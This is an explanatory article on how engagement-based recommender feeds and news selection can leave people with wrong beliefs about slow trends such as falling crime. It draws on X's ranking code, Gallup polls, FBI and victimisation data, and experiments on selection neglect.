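# How recommender systems and news AI shape public beliefs about long-term trends

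## What are engagement-ranked feeds, base rates and slow trends?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few of thousands of available items a website or app shows a particular person, and in what order. These systems now deliver much of the news. Few people count crimes or infections themselves, so their beliefs about them depend heavily on what news outlets publish and which of those stories the systems show them. Timing is part of the difficulty, because a murder can be reported on the day it happens, while a ten-year fall in murders has no scene for a reporter to visit and no particular day on which it becomes news. This raises the question of whether feeds built to hold attention leave people with wrong ideas about how common things are and how they are changing over time.

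### Base rates and slow trends

A base rate is how common something is in a whole population, such as murders per 100,000 people per year. The size of the population matters as much as the count, because 300 murders a year would be a catastrophe in a small town but a very low figure for a large country. A slow trend is a change that is small from day to day or month to month but large over years.

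An invented city of three million people has 300 murders a year, a base rate of 10 per 100,000. If the number falls by 5% every year, after ten years the city has about 180 murders a year, or 6 per 100,000, a drop of two fifths. In the first year there are about 25 murders a month, and the trend lowers that count by only about a tenth of a murder each month. Chance alone moves the monthly count by about five in either direction (the square root of 25, if the murders happen independently of one another), so nobody could see the decline in any single month's figures. In the tenth year the city still has a murder about every other day, enough for a newspaper to keep reporting murders regularly.

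### Building a feed

Social networks used to show a chronological feed of posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, comment on or share them. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to describe because it has published much of its code.

When a user opens the "For You" page on X, the system collects about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts match the user's past interests. It then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and every post more than 48 hours old. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced this process in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, using the code that X released in 2025.

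That last filter affects posts about slow trends. When a statistics office posts its yearly murder figures, the post stays in the pool of candidates for two days, and the figures don't return until somebody posts them again, while each new murder brings new posts. The code has a category of "evergreen" content with extra retrieval routes, but these are switched off by default in the released version, and the main pipeline applies the 48-hour rule to evergreen posts too.

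Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions on every remaining candidate. The description that X (2026) published with a rewritten version of its code lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, lingering on a post, and blocking, muting or reporting the author. The model bases its estimates on the user's own past responses. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, explains that most social media systems in effect base their predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts.

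### The scoring formula

The system then has to turn a list of predictions into a single number, so that it can compare one post with another. It multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The formula is not peculiar to X. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper on work done at Meta, describes the ranking of the Instagram feed in the same terms, as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, and notes that sums of this kind settle what people see on many major platforms. (Some of Instagram's predictions are amounts, such as expected time spent, instead of probabilities. The arithmetic is the same.)

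Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probability in each product is a forecast of what a user will do, whereas the weight is the platform's own judgment of how much that action is worth. X's published weights in 2023 were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026, X published new weights, cutting the weight for a reply to 5. Such a change can reorder millions of feeds even though nothing has changed in the world or in the users. Outsiders often cannot see it happen. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, all 30 weights were set to a default of zero because X kept the working values elsewhere.

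In an invented example of this sum, a platform gives a click a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 20. Two posts are candidates for the top of one user's feed. One presents ten years of crime statistics and the other describes a single attack.

| Action | Weight | Statistics: probability | Statistics: points | Attack: probability | Attack: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
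| Comment | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Share | 20 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.16 |
| Score | | | 0.07 | | 0.32 |

The post about the attack scores much higher than the statistics. It would score higher under any other set of positive weights too, because the user is more likely to click on it, comment on it and share it. To rank the statistics first, an engineer would have to add a new term to the formula, such as one for how informative a post is.

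The sum also has no term for the number of attacks in the city. If attacks fell by half and users responded to each one as before, every remaining attack would still score 0.32.

The attack post scores more than four times as high as the statistics, but it will not necessarily reach four times as many people. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point about Twitter's first code release in 2023, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but their reach might have risen by less or more than that, depending on the user and the post, and only Twitter could know. The numbers in the example are also invented, and finding out what ranking systems favour in practice requires audits of real feeds.

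Once the posts have scores, the system sorts them. It lowers the scores of posts from an author who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and it inserts advertisements and suggested accounts to follow. Whatever the user then does in the feed becomes data for the next round of predictions.

The record of a reply in this last step does not include the user's reason for replying. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues. They found that posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to be amplified into the For You page than posts in line with them. Bernstein attributes this to platforms treating all engagement as a wish for more, whether people engage because they agree or because they are angry. The finding is in some tension with Li and Gao's classing of replies as a sign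 of slow, effortful thought, since an angry reply takes effort too. A reader who answers the post about the attack by pointing out that crime has fallen for ten years may well raise the predicted chance of replying to the next post about an attack, and so see more of them.

### News sites, feeds and AI assistants

News sites, social feeds and AI assistants make different choices for their readers. On a news site or app, editors choose which events to report and which reports go at the top, and much of the result is the same for every reader. Some apps personalise it, and the Swiss site Watson has added a stream modelled on TikTok. A social feed takes posts by anybody and arranges them separately for each person, who usually comes across news there without looking for it. An AI assistant is a chatbot or search tool that answers questions about the news or summarises it in its own words. The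 user mostly picks the topic, and the system picks the sources, facts and phrasing. A user can therefore ask an assistant what has happened to the murder rate since 2016, which a feed is unlikely to show them.

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) gives the widest recent figures, covering 48 national markets. On average, 54% of people get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps. Social and video platforms lead for the first time, mainly because their own share has stayed about the same since 2020 while television has lost 13 percentage points and news sites and apps have lost 12. About 30% of people now call the platforms their main source of news, up from 22% five years ago, and 12% use no other source.

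AI assistants remain well behind as a news source. About 10% of people use AI chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 1% call them their main source. In the youngest group 17% use them, compared with 5% in the oldest. The most common use is asking a follow-up question (42% of these users), followed by asking for the latest news (35%) and asking for a summary (34%).

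American surveys disagree about how fast the use of AI chatbots for news is growing. In the Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, based on a survey from August 2025, 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75% never did. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source*, from July 2026, puts those shares at 19% and 61%. Part of this apparent doubling can easily come from differences between the two pollsters' samples, and the Reuters Institute found no increase in the United States over the year. In Verasight's survey, nearly equal shares got news at least sometimes from news sites and apps (76%), search engines (75%) and social media (75%). When a big story breaks, Americans are still most likely to go first to a news organisation they prefer (36%), followed by a search engine (28%) and social media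 (19%), according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media*, from December 2025.

The categories overlap more than the percentages show. A person who gets news on Facebook is often reading a newspaper's story, which an editor chose before a ranking system did. Base rates also matter when interpreting these percentages. More than four in ten people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. Among all people, the share is only 4%, compared with 17% for social media, largely because only 9% used chatbots for news across the markets where the Reuters Institute asked this.

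### From event to policy preference

Several steps connect a killing to a voter's wish for longer prison sentences. A journalist or bystander reports the killing, and a ranking system places the report high or low. Some people see it, some of those change what they believe about crime, and some of those may change what they want the government to do. Studies usually measure one or two of these steps, and people can easily assume the rest.

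Amplification is how much more often people see a kind of content under a ranking algorithm than under a stated baseline. If attacks make up 20 of every 100 posts in a ranked feed and 10 of every 100 in a chronological one, the algorithm amplifies them by a factor of two. The figure depends on the baseline. A chronological feed contains whatever the followed accounts chose to post, so a ranked feed that amplifies nothing relative to it could still be far from the base rate.

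Exposure, in turn, depends on everything else a person reads. Suppose our user gets a third of their news from that ranked feed and the rest from sources where attacks make up 10 items in 100. Attacks then make up about 13 in every 100 items the user sees, a rise of one third. Exposure doubles only for someone who gets all their news from the feed.

It is even harder to work out how a feed affects belief, because seeing more attacks need not lead anyone to conclude that there are more attacks. People go wrong if they treat what they happen to see as a fair sample (selection neglect), or if they judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), but a reader who knows how feeds work can discount what they show. Misperception also differs from salience. A misperception is a belief about a measurable fact that departs from the best data on it, such as the belief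 that murder in the invented city has risen. Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds or priorities. A resident may know that the murder rate has fallen to 6 per 100,000 and still think murder is the city's most urgent problem. Murder is highly salient to this resident, but they have no misperception about it and would learn nothing new from a chart of the true trend.

A study can show that a feed changes policy priorities, the last link, without showing that it changes beliefs about trends. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress,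 such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their party loyalties did not detectably change. Participants reported which policy areas mattered most, not how much crime they thought there was, so the result is evidence about salience but not about beliefs about the crime rate.

Switching the algorithm off does not necessarily reverse the effect of switching it on. People in the same experiment who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their political views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads users to follow new accounts, which they keep following after they switch it off. So if an experiment turns the ranking off and finds no effect, the ranking may still have changed people's views before the experiment began.

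## How wrong are people about crime and other slow trends?

In November 2026, the polling company Gallup asked American adults whether there was more or less crime in the country than a year earlier, and 46% said there was more. That was the lowest share since 2001, and 2025 was the only other year since then in which it fell below half (Asher, 2026, *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*).

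By contrast, the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that violent crime fell by 9.3% in 2025, property crime by 12.4% and murder by 18.1%. The murder rate, 4.1 per 100,000 people, tied with 1955 and 1956 as the lowest since the FBI began its estimates in 1936. Preliminary counts for the first half of 2026 show 23% fewer murders than in the same months of 2025.

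Police can count only the crimes they learn of. In 2024, they learned of about 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes, according to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025). These figures come from the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), in which the government asks a large sample of households about crimes they experienced, whether or not anyone called the police. The survey also found a fall in 2025. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports that property crime fell 19% and that violent crime other than simple assault (roughly, attacks without a weapon or serious injury) fell 25%. Simple assaults make up most of the survey's violent crime and barely changed, so the fall in total violent crime is within the margin of error. Neither source shows a national rise in any of its main categories.

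So nearly half of Americans got the direction of a large change wrong, provided that they meant by "crime" roughly what the statisticians mean.

### The record before and after social media

Gallup has asked Americans about crime in their own area since 1972 and in the whole country since 1989. Its 2007 article *Perceptions of Crime Problem Remain Curiously Negative* gives both series up to that year. The share saying there was more crime nationally was 84% in 1989, 89% in 1992, 71% in 1996, 41% in 2001 and 71% in 2007. Gallup found 68% in 2011. Gallup later reported that the share who saw U.S. crime as a serious problem rose in 2023 (*More Americans See U.S. Crime Problem as Serious*), then fell in 2024 (*Smaller Majorities Say Crime In U.S. Is Serious, Increasing*) and 2025 (*Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year*). The table compares some of these answers with the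 FBI's murder rates.

| Year of poll | "More crime" in the US | "More crime" locally | Murders per 100,000, year before | Murders per 100,000, that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 71% | 51% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2011 | 68% | 48% | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 2023 | 77% | 55% | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2024 | 64% | 49% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 49% | 30% | 5.1 | 4.1 |

The murder rate did not rise in any of these years. Murder is a small part of crime, but the pattern is similar for crime overall. In *Perception and Reality*, a study for the Council on Criminal Justice, Lopez and Graham (2026) calculate that from 2005 to 2024 an average of 69% of Americans said crime had gone up over the year, though crime rates fell nearly every year. Between 2006 and 2025, the burglary rate in FBI data fell by 74%, from 732 to 194 per 100,000 people, and the robbery rate fell by two thirds.

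However, Gallup asks only how crime has changed over the past year. A person could answer "more" every October without considering what those answers imply about crime since 2006. The polls are good evidence that people misjudge whether crime rose or fell from one year to the next, but weaker evidence about what they believe has happened over twenty years.

The misjudgement is older than social media. In 1996, eight years before Facebook opened, 71% said crime was rising, though it had been falling for several years. The share who said crime was rising nationally climbed from 41% in 2001 to 67% in 2005, when hardly anyone had a ranked feed, and then stayed near that level for most of the two decades in which such feeds spread. If feeds had a large effect of their own on this belief, the share would probably have risen further. But feeds may have replaced the influence of television news as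 its audience shrank, which would have kept the share about the same.

### When the public is roughly right

People do notice some large changes. The share saying "more" fell through the 1990s as crime fell, though it lagged well behind, and 52% still saw a rise in 1998. Gallup attributes the series' low, 41% in October 2001, to the attacks of 11 September, after which Americans rated national conditions more favourably in general. But the share had already fallen to 47% by the summer of 2000, so the attacks can't explain most of the improvement.

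Public alarm in the early 2020s also had some basis. In the victimisation survey, violent crime rose from 16.5 per 1,000 people in 2021 to 23.5 in 2022. In 2022 a record 56% told Gallup that crime in their own area had gone up. In 2023, 28% said that someone in their household had been a victim of crime in the past year, up from 20% in 2020. The FBI's figures show no such jump. Its murder rate was the same in 2022 as in 2020 and its robbery rate was slightly lower, while its 2021 estimates rest on too few police agencies to compare with other years. Whether the public was right about 2022 therefore depends on which official source is correct.

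People can also miss a real increase. Murder rose by nearly a third in 2020, the sharpest change in the FBI's twenty-year series, yet the share of people who thought crime had risen in their area fell from 43% to 38%. Fear of walking alone at night fell too. Lopez and Graham conclude that worry about crime rarely follows the overall crime rate but does respond to large shifts in homicide. Their conclusion fits the years after 2022 better than 2020, when many people were staying at home.

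### Republicans and Democrats change places

In October 2024, 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said crime had risen, the widest gap since Gallup began asking the national question. The figures were 54% and 46% in October 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025), and 35% and 45% in November 2026. All of the Democrats' change and about two thirds of the Republicans' came between October 2024 and October 2025, during which Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president.

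Recommender feeds don't easily explain a swing like this. If engagement-based ranking leads people to overestimate crime by showing them too many violent stories, it should push heavy users in both parties the same way, and the push should change slowly, since the ranking works in much the same way from one October to the next. That gives no reason to expect the share who say crime has risen to fall by 36 points in one party in a year while rising by 17 in the other. The change of president explains the swing well, since Asher counts only 5 of the last 32 surveyed years in which members of the president's party were more likely than their opponents to say crime had risen.

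Partisanship is an alternative to feeds as an explanation of the swing, but both could contribute. When the presidency changes hands, politicians and commentators on each side change what they emphasise, and a personalised feed may deliver each side's new message to the people most likely to respond to it. The Marshall Project's *Are Americans Worried About Crime?* (2025) cites a survey in which 95% of Republicans who relied mainly on Fox News or other conservative outlets supported sending the National Guard into cities, compared with 70% of other Republicans. However, that result concerns a policy rather than the crime rate, and people choose outlets that already suit them.

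Partisanship doesn't explain the whole change either. If the parties had swapped roles, about 90% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans would now say crime was rising. The actual figures are 45% and 35%, so the average of the two parties has dropped from about 60% to 40%. Among independents, who have no president of their own to defend, the share fell from 78% in 2023 to 68% in 2024 and 49% in 2025, as we would expect if people were learning of a real decline. Democrats may instead react less strongly than Republicans to a president they oppose, and two years of data can't separate these explanations.

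Lopez and Graham's statistical models find no significant effect of party, but this does not necessarily contradict the polls. The models use answers from about 7,500 people between 2009 and 2021 to estimate how each characteristic is related to beliefs about crime when the others, including approval of the president, are held fixed. Approval is one of the main ways in which party loyalty would affect the answer, so holding it fixed removes much of the effect of party. Approval was associated with 55% lower odds of saying that national crime had risen, equivalent to a chance of about 51% instead of 70%. Lopez and Graham also warn that the influence may run the other way, since some people may approve of a president because they think crime is down.

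### Their own streets and the rest of the country

Americans have long thought that crime is worse elsewhere. On average, the share who say crime is rising nationally is about 20 percentage points higher than the share who say it is rising locally. The gap is even wider when people judge how serious crime is. In 2025, 49% called crime in the country extremely or very serious, but only 12% said that of their own area.

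The FBI found that violent crime fell in 2025 in every population group it tracks, from cities of more than a million people to rural counties. Rising crime in a few places where most people don't live therefore can't explain the gap between people's national and local judgements. Most of the error must lie in the national judgement, which people can't check against their own surroundings and have to take from the media. The gap is probably the best sign in these polls that the media affect beliefs about crime. It doesn't show that ranked feeds in particular are responsible, because it was just as plain in 2007, when 57% called the national problem serious and 15% the local one. The gap may also arise partly because some people think well of the place where they live.

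Personal experience does affect people's beliefs about crime trends. In Lopez and Graham's models, each additional type of crime a household had experienced raised the odds of believing that crime had increased locally by 56%, and nationally by 30%. People worried more in counties with more property crime, but violent crime made no detectable difference after controlling for the other variables. Property crimes were about seven times as common as violent ones in the counties studied, so many more residents would have encountered them.

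Party loyalty also affects how people answer questions about local crime. In 2024, 69% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats said that crime in their own area had risen. The Marshall Project looked at 25 years of Gallup surveys and found that people, especially Republicans, are less afraid to walk near home at night when their party holds the presidency.

People can be especially wrong about crime in cities where they don't live. Gallup asks how safe 16 large cities are, and Asher notes that of the six with the worst reputations, all but Los Angeles are on course for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years. Some reputations have changed. *Washington, D.C., New York Reach New Highs in Perceived Safety* (Saad, 2026) reports the best ratings for those two cities since 1990, alongside record lows for Minneapolis and Seattle. Republicans and Democrats now disagree enormously about which cities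 are safe, which they mostly didn't twenty years ago. Ranked feeds spread during those twenty years, but the parties also moved apart on many other subjects, so the timing is only weak evidence that feeds caused the disagreement.

### What counts as crime

Gallup doesn't define "crime" for its respondents, and different kinds of crime often move in different directions. In 2020 the murder rate rose by nearly a third and aggravated assault by 12%, while robbery fell by 9% and ordinary theft by 10%. Someone thinking of shootings and someone thinking of stolen bicycles could have given opposite answers that year and both been right. In 2023, when 77% of respondents said crime was rising, murder fell but car theft rose by 13%.

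Fraud makes the difficulty worse. In 2025, 69% of Americans said they worried at least occasionally about identity theft and 53% about being tricked by a scammer, but only 22% about being murdered. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026) estimates that scam losses reached $68 billion in 2025. Both the police figures and the victimisation survey leave fraud out of their headline totals for violent and property crime. So a respondent who says "more" because of a run of fraudulent phone calls has not contradicted those totals, although a single year's losses can't show that scams are increasing.

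Official crime estimates also depend on how survey questions are worded. The Bureau of Justice Statistics ran the old and new versions of its victimisation questionnaire side by side in 2024. The old version produced an estimate of 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people, and the new one produced 28.7. *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) notes that the gap was generally larger for crimes that victims report less often. Because of the redesign, nobody can yet join the 2025 figures to the older series. The redesign does not affect the fall from 2024 to 2025, since both figures come from the new version.

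### Guesses and party cheering

Many respondents probably have no firm belief about the crime rate. Gallup offers them "more" or "less", and records "about the same" only when someone volunteers it. In 2007, "about the same" was arguably the best answer, because the murder rate had not changed and robbery, assault and burglary had each fallen by less than 2%. Only 8% of respondents gave that answer, while 86% said "more" or "less" and 6% had no opinion.

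People polled about recent crime trends had little data to rely on. The FBI did not publish its full figures for 2025 until August 2026, so people whom Gallup polled in October 2025 could not have looked up the year they were asked about. In October 2024, the newest federal figures were for 2023, and they conflicted: the FBI reported a decrease, while the victimisation survey showed no change. Some apparent misperceptions may be guesses by people who assume that things generally get worse.

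The question also records only the direction of change. Somebody who thinks murder fell by 1% in 2025 gives the same answer as somebody who knows it fell by 18%. Asher suspects that few people appreciate how large the decline has been, so the polls may make the public look better informed about it than it is.

Other respondents may know or suspect the facts but say something else. John Roman of the research group NORC told the Marshall Project that a growing number of people in both parties answer questions about crime to signal support for their side, even when their answers conflict with their own experience. If so, part of the swing since 2024 is a change in what people tell pollsters, not in what they believe. Researchers could test this by paying respondents for correct answers, so that a wrong answer given out of party loyalty would cost them money, and measuring how much of the gap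 between the parties disappears.

R Street Institute's *The Perception Paradox*, a policy study from September 2026, says the mismatch between belief and data "is not a polling artifact". That is probably right about the general tendency to believe crime is rising. Answering surveys to support one's party pushes Republicans' and Democrats' answers apart, but it can't easily explain why 68% of independents said crime was rising in 2024, or why most Americans said so in 1996. The claim is much less secure when applied to the size of the gap between the parties in any one year.

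Believing that crime is rising also doesn't mean people consider it a priority. In 1994, when Congress passed major anti-crime legislation, an average of 42% of Americans named crime as the country's most important problem. In 2023 only 3% did, although a record 63% called the national crime problem extremely or very serious. The share who thought crime was rising changed much less, from 87% in late 1993 to 77% in 2023.

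Crime may be an unusual slow trend because American parties campaign on it. Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's US social research, told the Marshall Project that the more party leaders discuss an issue, the further apart their supporters move. Of five responses to crime in Gallup's October 2025 poll, sending troops into cities divided the parties most, while holding parents legally responsible for a child's gun crime hardly divided them. Those questions were about policy, but party leaders may well have the same effect on beliefs about facts. People could be just as wrong about a trend that neither party discusses, without their answers changing whenever the White House changes hands.

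## How can true stories leave people with false beliefs about a trend?

For most of two decades, a majority of Americans told Gallup that crime was rising, though it was actually falling. They could have made this mistake even if every crime story they read was accurate. The number of crime stories a person sees depends on how many crimes happen and what share of them reach that person as stories. If that share grows faster than the number of crimes shrinks, people see more crime stories each year even as crime falls.

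### The selection formula

Let e be a type of event, such as a burglary. Write f(e) for how often such events happen, and s(e) for the probability that any one of them reaches a given reader, after a journalist has decided whether to report it and a ranking system has decided whether to show it. What the reader sees is then proportional (∝) to the product of the two:

seen(e) ∝ f(e) × s(e)

A reader who knew s(e) could recover the true frequencies by dividing what they saw by s(e). A reader who never thought about selection would not divide by anything. An exponent λ (lambda), which runs from 0 to 1, covers these two readers and everyone between them:

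inferred(e) ∝ f(e) × s(e)^λ

When λ is 0, s(e) drops out of the formula and the reader infers the true frequencies. When λ is 1, the reader assumes the frequencies in the feed are the true ones, which is complete selection neglect. We can apply the formula to a trend by treating crimes in two years as two types of event.

Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes in one year and the number falls by 5% a year, to about 599 ten years later. Over the same period, the share of crimes that reach one resident's feed rises from 2% to 5%, perhaps because more people post videos from their doorbell cameras. The resident sees 20 crime stories in the first year and 30 in the last. Crime has fallen by 40% and crime stories have increased by 50%. What the resident concludes depends on λ:

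| λ | Change in crime that the resident infers |
|---|---|
| 0 (full correction) | −40% |
| 0.25 | −25% |
| 0.5 | −5% |
| 0.75 | +19% |
| 1 (full neglect) | +50% |

The inferred change switches from a fall to a rise when λ is about 0.56, so a resident can make a fair attempt to correct for selection and still get the direction of the change wrong.

The share of crimes that get covered can also rise without anybody becoming more interested in crime. A local news site that runs 20 crime stories every year, however many crimes there are, covers 2% of them when there are 1,000 and 3.3% when there are 599. Readers who don't allow for how stories are selected will think crime hasn't changed. Engagement-based ranking may have a similar effect, since its scores don't depend on how many crimes there were.

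If the share stayed at 2%, the resident would see 20 stories in the first year and 12 in the last, and would correctly infer a 40% fall even with λ at 1. But steady selection can badly distort beliefs about the mix of crimes. If 10 of the 1,000 crimes are murders, and half of all murders but only 1% of other crimes reach the feed, the resident sees five murders and about ten other crimes. If they neglect selection, they will think that a third of all crimes are murders, when the true share is 1%.

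Heavy coverage of violence can't by itself explain why people think violence is increasing. Either the way stories are selected must have changed over the years, or people must be comparing the present with a past they learned about in some other way. For example, someone who learns about today's crime from a feed but judges crime in the 1990s by memories of a quiet childhood is comparing two very different samples. They are far more likely to have heard about a present crime than a past one, so they may infer a rise even if the feed has selected crimes in the same way for as long as they have used it.

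### Why slow trends are hard to report

An outlet can also mislead readers by choosing which comparisons to report. The same city has about 83 crimes a month in the first year. If crimes happen independently, chance typically moves the difference between two counts by about the square root of their sum. The table compares this chance variation with the fall an observer would be trying to detect.

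| Comparison | Expected fall | Typical chance variation | Probability of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month with the month before | 0.4 | 13 | 47% |
| A year with the year before | 50 | 44 | 13% |
| A decade with the decade before | 3,220 | 113 | practically zero |

Nearly half of all months are worse than the month before, although the city is becoming steadily safer. The probability that a year is worse than the year before rises slowly after the first two years, reaching 18% by the end of the decade, because chance matters more when there are fewer crimes to count. Real crimes also cluster, for example when one gang retaliates against another, and this would make false alarms more common than in the table.

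Ten years of monthly figures allow 119 comparisons between neighbouring months, and about 56 of them will show an increase. An outlet that reports only increases could therefore publish a true story roughly every two months.

Reporting the decreases as well would do little to reveal the trend. If crime were not falling, there would be about 58 increases in the ten years instead of 56. (The rest would be decreases, plus a few months that exactly matched the one before.) Even a reader who knew whether crime rose or fell each month couldn't tell a city where crime has fallen by 40% from a city where it hasn't changed. The reader would have to look at the counts and notice that early reports describe a rise from 78 crimes to 90, while late ones describe a rise from 46 to 57.

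National figures are much steadier. In a country of 100 such cities, the yearly total would practically never rise. But crime would rise in about 13 of the cities in any given year, and a national outlet could report on those. It could also focus on whichever type of crime had risen.

Only the ten-year comparison in the table reliably shows the decline, but there is no particular day when that decline becomes news. A 5% annual change also compounds, and people tend to underestimate compounding. This bias matters more for fast-growing technologies than for crime.

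### What readers do with a selected sample

The size of λ depends on people, and *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested something very close to it in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side the participant had guessed and held back those on the other side, except for a few it added if it would otherwise have revealed fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

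In one task, participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The participants' average answer was 119. A control group got the same information but saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and their average answer was 110.

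Enke measures neglect with a parameter that runs from 0 to 1, like λ, but it sets the weights in an average of the correct and naive estimates, whereas λ is an exponent. The parameter averaged about 0.5, but few participants were consistently halfway between the extremes. About 60% fitted best at one of the extremes, either correcting fully for the missing numbers or ignoring them. Only about half of the participants followed a stable rule from task to task, and 87% of those were at one of the extremes.

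If news readers are similar, the experiment suggests that some people in our example city know that crime has fallen by 40%, others believe that it has risen by 50%, and few hold a view in between. An average λ of 0.5 would be a poor guide to public opinion there, because it would suggest that people think crime has barely changed.

Most of the people who ignored the missing numbers were able to correct for them. When Enke asked participants directly for the average of a set of numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. Average neglect fell from 0.5 to 0.3 when participants got a one-sentence hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer did not show. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased neglect, even when correcting for the missing ones was just as easy. Participants who had learned the true answers to six earlier tasks did no better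 than others. These results fit well with Enke's conclusion that the missing numbers often didn't come to mind at all.

The same thing can easily happen with news. Enke observes that newspapers rarely print headlines such as "No terror attack in Afghanistan today", so nothing prompts a reader to think of the days without an attack. But we can't infer from the experiment how large λ is for news. Neglect could be worse outside the laboratory, because the participants knew the selection rule exactly and nobody scrolling through a feed does. It could also be weaker, because many people are already suspicious of the news and have some idea that it concentrates on violence, whereas the participants had no prior experience of Enke's computer.

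Readers also remember only some of the stories they see. People using the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, judge from the examples they can recall. Enke treats this as a related but separate problem. Experiments on availability usually show that irrelevant information affects people's judgments, for instance through what they happen to recall, while Enke's participants neglected relevant information. We can include memory in the formula by defining s(e) as the probability that a crime reaches the reader and that the reader later recalls it. A resident who vividly remembers one stabbing and has forgotten twenty bicycle thefts will overestimate stabbings even if the feed showed all 21 crimes. Knowing how the feed works would not correct this error, because it comes from the resident's memory.

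People may also broaden a category as examples of it become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed participants a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, participants began to call purple dots blue. The same thing happened with faces and research proposals. Participants who saw fewer and fewer threatening faces started to judge neutral ones as threats, and those who saw fewer unethical proposals started to reject harmless ones. The effect persisted even when the experimenters warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

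Selection can't explain this result, because the participants saw every dot. If people judge crime in a similar way, they could miss a decline even when they see every crime. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 incidents a year that residents consider serious, and these fall to 60. If residents have meanwhile begun to count 40 lesser incidents as serious, they will still count 100. An editor who picks the week's serious crimes could make the same shift, and readers would then see as many "serious" crimes as before.

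It is uncertain how far this applies to slow trends. Levari and colleagues changed how common things were within a single session, while crime rates change over years. They also asked people to classify what was in front of them, not whether it had become more common. Rarity doesn't always widen a category, since people who search images for a target tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Adopting a stricter standard for what counts as violence isn't wrong in itself. It produces a misperception only if somebody counts today's incidents by the new standard, compares them with a past counted by the old one, and concludes that violence has not declined.

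### The case for reporting the unusual

A newspaper that covered events in proportion to how often they happen would be nearly useless, even though s(e) in the formula would then be the same for every event and readers could safely neglect selection. In a city with 10 murders among 1,000 crimes, 99 of every 100 crime stories would be about crimes other than murder, mostly thefts, and most murders would go unreported. *What is Newsworthy?* (Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) rejects proportional coverage with the example of a weather report that gives equal attention to snowy and sunny days in Los Angeles.

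In *News media and delegated information choice*, Nimark and Pitschner (2019) examine how an editor who only wants to help readers should choose stories. Nobody has time to follow everything that might matter to them. A reader could pick one topic in advance and hear about it every day, or could let an editor look at everything that happened and then choose what to report. Nimark and Pitschner prove that letting the editor choose can always reduce the reader's remaining uncertainty.

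One reason is that readers can also draw conclusions from which stories an editor chooses. An earlier draft, *Delegated Information Choice* (2016), describes a San Francisco newspaper that always covers important local events. If it contains only stories about New York one day, a reader who knows this policy can conclude that nothing important has happened in San Francisco.

Suppose a newspaper has room for one story a day, and San Francisco and New York each have an important event on one day in ten. The newspaper reports the San Francisco event if there is one, and otherwise reports whatever happened in New York. On nine days out of ten, readers get a New York story and can also infer that nothing important happened in San Francisco. A newspaper that reported on San Francisco every day would leave them uncertain about New York every day. The first newspaper's readers know more, even though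 its stories are a very unrepresentative sample of life in San Francisco.

Armona and colleagues ask which figures an editor should report. In their model, a viewer must make a decision that depends on a number, such as the unemployment rate, and has an expectation of what that number will be. The viewer can make the best decision if the editor reports the number, and otherwise acts on the expectation. But a report takes up time that could go to another story. A benevolent editor should therefore report the number when the viewer would lose more by acting on the expectation than the other story is worth.

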